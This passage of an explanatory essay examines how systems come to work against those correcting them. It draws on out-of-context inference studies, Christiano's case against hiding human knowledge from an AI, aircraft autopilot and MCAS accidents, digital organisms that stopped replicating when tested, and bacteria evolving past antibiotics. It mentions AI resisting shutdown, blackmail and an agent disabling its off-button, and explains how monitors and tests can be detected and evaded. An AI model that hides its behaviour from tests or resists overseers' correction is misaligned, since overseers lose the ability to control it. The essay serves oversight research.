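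Tice and colleagues' results point the same way. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about AIs that behave well in difficult situations, at about 1 per cent of the training text, worked better, lowering the rate to 9 per cent. On the textbook questions, for which they had written no documents, it fell to 6 per cent.

### Working out what the data leave out

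Even a perfect filter removes only what the documents state outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can recover a missing fact from indirect evidence spread across its training data. They invented the name "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of examples, each giving the city's approximate distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 km away.

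To locate City 50337, a model would have to combine examples that appeared separately in training. A distance of 5,800 km from New York places the city somewhere on a huge circle. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance picks one of them. Treutlein and colleagues then asked what country the city was in and what people ate there, without showing any of the distances again or letting the model reason in writing. The model gave the right answer (France, for one of the five hidden cities) more often than their baseline did.

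Models also learned a coin's bias from individual flips, and a function's definition from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. The ability was unreliable, and the models failed completely on some functions.

Other results are mixed. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that the models it tested had limited ability to combine facts from training, even when the facts appeared side by side. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could later infer which chatbot had produced some examples, though not for every behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini couldn't do it at all. An earlier study, *Taken out of context* (2023), found that a related skill improved with model size. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these,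 so the results probably understate what a current model can infer.

The city experiment is less worrying, though, for a system that has never had human data. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including its location and its food, and only had to match an unfamiliar label to it. A system with no knowledge of people would have nothing similar to match its evidence to. Its task would be closer to the coin experiment, which required only finding a regularity in the data. Such a system could learn that freezes in the warehouse follow office hours without coming close to forming the idea of a supervisor who wants something.

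The danger is greater for a system that knows about people in general and lacks only certain facts, because it can then infer much more from a small hint. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model began to behave in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

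### Security through obscurity

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding facts about people from an AI as a possible way to make it answer honestly. If people train an AI by rewarding the answers they think are right, it might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what its judges would say. Predicting the judges earns at least as much reward, and more whenever they are mistaken. An AI that knew too little about people to predict them might answer honestly instead.

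Christiano thought withholding knowledge of people probably wouldn't work. Some information about people always leaks, because the things they make reflect how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. Training also supplies information, since a system that learns which answers people accept is learning how they see the world.

His broader worry was that the method amounts to "security through obscurity", which in computer security means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Such protection fails once the attacker finds out. The hidden facts about people stay the same while AI systems get better at inferring them, so a design that is safe with one system may be unsafe with its successor, and nothing in the design would show the change.

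It is also hard to check whether knowledge of people has been withheld from a model. A flexible probe may have learned facts about people from its own training examples rather than from the network, and a simple probe may miss what the network encodes, as linear probes at first missed the board state in Othello-GPT.

Christiano accepted that moderate leaks might do no harm and that hiding information would block the specific arguments he had given for expecting dishonesty. He would reconsider the idea if other approaches failed.

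The case for withholding knowledge of people is stronger when it is one safeguard among several. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted some attacks better than either did alone, because each covered a weakness of the other. Ignorance of people would probably have prevented the blackmail, even if it did nothing about the maths problems. But it would also take away one way of controlling the system. Clarified instructions ended resistance in DeepMind's test only because the models understood a written request, and overseers could not use such instructions on a system that knew nothing of people.

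A less drastic option is to let the system know about people and withhold only the details of how its overseers watch it, such as which logs they read or where they keep a second switch. Few documents contain those details, so they are more like the specialist biology that a filter can remove. But a capable system may infer fixed details from what it sees, which is the weakness Christiano described.

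Christiano preferred another kind of secrecy. He suggested adding more AI systems to the training process to keep it too complex for the AI being trained to predict, and compared this to hiding a secret key instead of the design of the lock. Overseers can also use secret keys. Suppose the warehouse supervisor inspects one shift in every twenty and picks it by rolling a twenty-sided die. An agent with a perfect model of her character still has only a 5 per cent chance of guessing which shift she will inspect, and she can roll again for the next twenty. If she picks shifts by habit, an agent that has seen enough inspections can learn when to expect her.

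## Aircraft automation, digital organisms and bacteria

The language models in the last section were trained on text about overseers and off-switches. An autopilot, a small program that copies itself and a bacterium have no concept of either, and nobody suspects that they contain a hidden model of people. Yet each has worked against people who were trying to correct or limit it, and none of these cases came from a test of AI.

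### An autopilot that trimmed against the pilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R with 271 people on board, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, to land. The first officer was flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sets the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb away. He pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the landing path, and the captain told him to disengage the go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of them switched on both autopilots. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission does not determine which pilot did it. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots steered for a climb while the first officer kept pushing down.

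Two surfaces on the tail raise or lower an aircraft's nose. The horizontal stabilizer is the small rear wing, and the elevators are flaps hinged to its back edge. On this aircraft, a hard enough push on the wheel disconnected the autopilot from the elevators but left it controlling the stabilizer, which has about three times their area. The first officer held the elevators nose-down while the autopilot moved the stabilizer nose-up to keep the aircraft on its programmed climb.

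| Seconds after the slip | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go lever, and thrust rises |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on in go-around mode while he is still pushing the wheel |
| 15, 29 and 34 | He apparently presses the trim switch on the wheel, which does nothing while an autopilot is on |
| About 31 | The stabilizer, which started at −5.3°, reaches −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit |
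| 44 | He disconnects both autopilots, and the stabilizer stays at −12.3° |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling adds thrust, which pushes the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel as far forward as it will go, but the aircraft starts to climb |
| 66 | He gives up the landing and adds thrust, and the climb steepens |
| 86 | The aircraft, already stalled, peaks at about 1,730 feet and begins to dive |
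| 100 | It hits the ground, and 264 people die |

While the pilot's push kept the aircraft off its programmed path, the stabilizer kept moving nose-up until it was near its limit, much as the running total grows in integral control. It was still there when the first officer disconnected the autopilots. Two seconds later, he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The Commission thinks the captain didn't know where the stabilizer was even after he took over. The aircraft had no device to warn the crew that they and the autopilot were giving opposite commands.

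The autopilot had no information about what the pilots wanted, but in most of its other modes a force of about 15 kg on the wheel disconnected it. Engineers had in effect decided, for each mode, whether the autopilot would treat a push as a pilot's correction or as a disturbance to cancel. Langlois and Everitt's experimenter makes a similar decision when she chooses which action to record after an override.

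Airbus had already seen pilots and autopilots work against each other in serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 it offered airlines new software that would let the same 15 kg push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, provided the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the change "Recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, but none of the computers needed repair before the crash. The Commission believes that the new software would have kept the aircraft from entering its dangerous state.

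The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways when a pilot opposed them, at any altitude. It recommended that Airbus autopilots do the same and that pilots be alerted whenever the stabilizer was moving. The remedy was a force threshold for disconnecting the autopilot. The autopilot therefore also needed no concept of a person to give way to one, because an engineer had anticipated that a pilot might push against it.

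### Trim that came back on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the stabilizer nose-down during manual flight when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. It took that angle from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta carrying 189 people. Its left sensor read 21° too high. MCAS worked only when the wing flaps were fully retracted, so it began in earnest about five minutes into the flight, when the flaps were retracted for the second time.

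MCAS then repeatedly trimmed the nose down for a few seconds. Each time, the captain pressed his trim switch to bring it back up, and MCAS stopped at once, but it started again about five seconds after he let go. He countered 21 activations in just over five minutes, keeping the trim setting between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down. Then he asked the first officer to take over.

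| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim setting | Pull on his control column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not given |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds in all | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg |

MCAS had just started again when the recording stopped. Over these four exchanges, MCAS trimmed down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for 10. He pulled hard on the column throughout, but the stabilizer overpowered the elevators, as it had at Nagoya. The plane crashed, killing everyone on board.

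MCAS gave way whenever a pilot pressed the trim switch and did not push harder in response, but each press also reset it. About five seconds after the pilot let go, it could act again, and trimming could not change the faulty sensor's high reading. If nobody had trimmed, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer nose-down once and then stopped. A system can therefore defeat its overseers by repeating the same action, if they have to correct it every fifteen seconds without missing once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing's simulator tests never included repeated activations, and the company assumed that crews would deal with a malfunction within three seconds.

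The pilots also had two cut-out switches that removed electric power from the stabilizer's trim. The crew who flew the same aircraft with the same fault the night before used these switches and landed safely. Once they had done so, MCAS's activations had no effect. MCAS did nothing to prevent pilots from using the switches.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the switches, on 10 March 2019, but still crashed. According to Aviation Safety Network, the captain had held his trim switch for nine seconds, which fully countered the second MCAS activation but left the aircraft somewhat nose-down. When MCAS next commanded nose-down trim, the stabilizer didn't move, which is consistent with the crew having cut the power. With the power off, they had to turn the stabilizer by hand, and The Independent reports that they couldn't because the aircraft was flying too fast. They switched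 the power back on and trimmed up briefly twice. Five seconds later, according to Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary*, MCAS trimmed down again and they lost control. All 157 people on board died.

In both aircraft, the off-switch worked, but the danger remained because switching off the software did not undo its changes to the stabilizer. Anyone overseeing a machine that acts on the world could face the same problem if they stop it late.

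These accidents are weak evidence about how often automation defeats people, because investigators write long reports on crashes, while far fewer people hear of a flight like the one the night before. They are also no evidence about what a system might learn, because engineers wrote the rules that the autopilot and MCAS followed, and neither system changed with experience. Neither had an objective that being switched off would hinder, so neither had anything like the lost reward that taught Riedl and Harrison's agent to disable its button. Testing whether something without a concept of people can acquire a way around an intervention requires a process that changes behaviour, such as evolution.

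### Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

The computer scientist Charles Ofria studies evolution with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. Some perform calculations that earn them extra processing speed, so they copy themselves sooner and spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers in the field, including one about an experiment by Ofria.

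Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations without their also evolving to replicate faster. He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same input numbers, while the main environment gave them varied ones. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. The system deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so those that didn't replicate during the test survived. Lehman and colleagues describe this as playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms had no information about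 Ofria or his purposes, but a few numbers were enough to distinguish the test from the main environment. The agent in the absent-supervisor gridworld used its one bit in the same way.

Ofria then gave the test random inputs drawn from the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the speed-up calculations only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could run faster afterwards.

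A test that samples each organism's behaviour once has to catch every copy of a mutation, because a single survivor can found a faster lineage. If the same mutation that produces the speed-up half the time arises ten separate times, the chance that the test catches all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Even a mutation that produced the speed-up 90 per cent of the time would have a 65 per cent chance of getting past the test at least once in ten attempts.

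Dropping the separate test finally worked. Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and had the system delete, during the run, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain an advantage by replicating slowly only when tested.

The story comes from a collection of surprises, so we can't infer from it how often evolution finds such tricks. In this case evolution did so twice, the second time after the experimenter had closed the first loophole. The experimenter still won, but he could inspect the whole simulated world and rewrite its rules, which few overseers can do.

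### Bacteria and a rising dose

In *Spatiotemporal Microbial Evolution on Antibiotic Landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) made it possible to watch bacteria evolve to overcome an intervention. They built a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide, divided it into bands, and filled it with a nutrient jelly topped by a softer layer that bacteria can swim through. The bands at the two ends contained no antibiotic. The next band in from each end contained slightly more than the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli*, and each band after that, toward the middle, contained ten times as much as the one before. The middle band contained a thousand times the weakest dose.

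The researchers put *E. coli* in at the drug-free ends and filmed the dish from above. The bacteria spread until they reached the first dose and stopped. Later, a mutant that could tolerate that dose crossed the boundary at one point, and its descendants spread across the band until they stopped at the next dose. The bacteria reached the middle in about ten days with the antibiotic trimethoprim and in about twelve with another, ciprofloxacin.

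When Baym and colleagues made the first increase in antibiotic dose too large, the bacteria stayed at the boundary. They could adapt to a strong dose only after adapting to a weaker one. So the same dose could stop the ancestors completely but leave descendants unaffected if they had spread through the bands of intermediate doses.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the step matters so much. Suppose that one cell in a hundred million carries a mutation that multiplies the dose it can tolerate by ten. A billion cells waiting at the boundary will include about ten such mutants, enough to cross a tenfold step. If a step requires two such mutations at once, only one cell in 10¹⁶ will have both, and a crowd of a billion would contain one about once in ten million experiments. With a band in between, the first mutant multiplies until it has a billion descendants, and the second mutation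 is then as easy to find as the first. (Real mutations vary in their effects and don't simply multiply.)

OpenAI deliberately used a similar series of steps when it gradually widened the range of simulated conditions for its robot hand. An overseer who starts with mild corrections and strengthens them each time a system gets around them may be creating the same kind of series by accident.

The fittest bacteria weren't always at the advancing front. Some highly resistant mutants arose behind it and stayed there because less resistant relatives had already used up the food around them. When the researchers moved some of these trapped mutants to the front, the mutants grew into regions that the bacteria there could not enter. How quickly a population gets past an intervention therefore depends on where its variants arise as well as on whether they exist.

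### Whether something has to survive the intervention

In both evolved cases, the way around the intervention spread only because some organisms encountered the intervention, survived and reproduced. Ofria's last method stopped the digital organisms, and the steep first step stopped the bacteria, because neither left any such survivors.

Mutations arise at random, whether or not an antibiotic is present, so a bacterium can be resistant the first time it meets the drug, without having learned from exposure. Exposure then makes its descendants the majority. A weak intervention can therefore fail on first use against a large and varied population, as the tenfold step does in the calculation above. The gridworld learners, by contrast, had to lose reward to interruptions before they acted against them.

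Training an AI system has some of the features that made these escapes possible. In simulation, a system that is shut down loses only one episode. Evolution strategies, like the one that learned to behave well only in its supervisor's simulation, select in a fairly literal sense. Developers also select when they test versions of a model and release the ones that pass, although they choose among a handful, while Ofria's system tested a constant stream of mutants. If developers train new versions to pass the same test, the pressure to pass it becomes much stronger.

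A single deployed robot is in a different position. If its overseer permanently shuts it down at the first offence and nobody uses the record to train another robot, the offence does not affect later robots. If engineers add the record to the next version's training data, the successor is exposed to the offence that got its predecessor shut down. Permanent shutdown then protects the overseer against that robot, but not necessarily against its replacements.

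The bacteria and the digital organisms could not plan ahead, so a steep first step reliably stopped them. The planner at the warehouse gate could get past such a step without needing any survivors, provided its model predicted what the gate would do. So the bacteria stalling at the first high dose gives little reassurance about a system that can plan.
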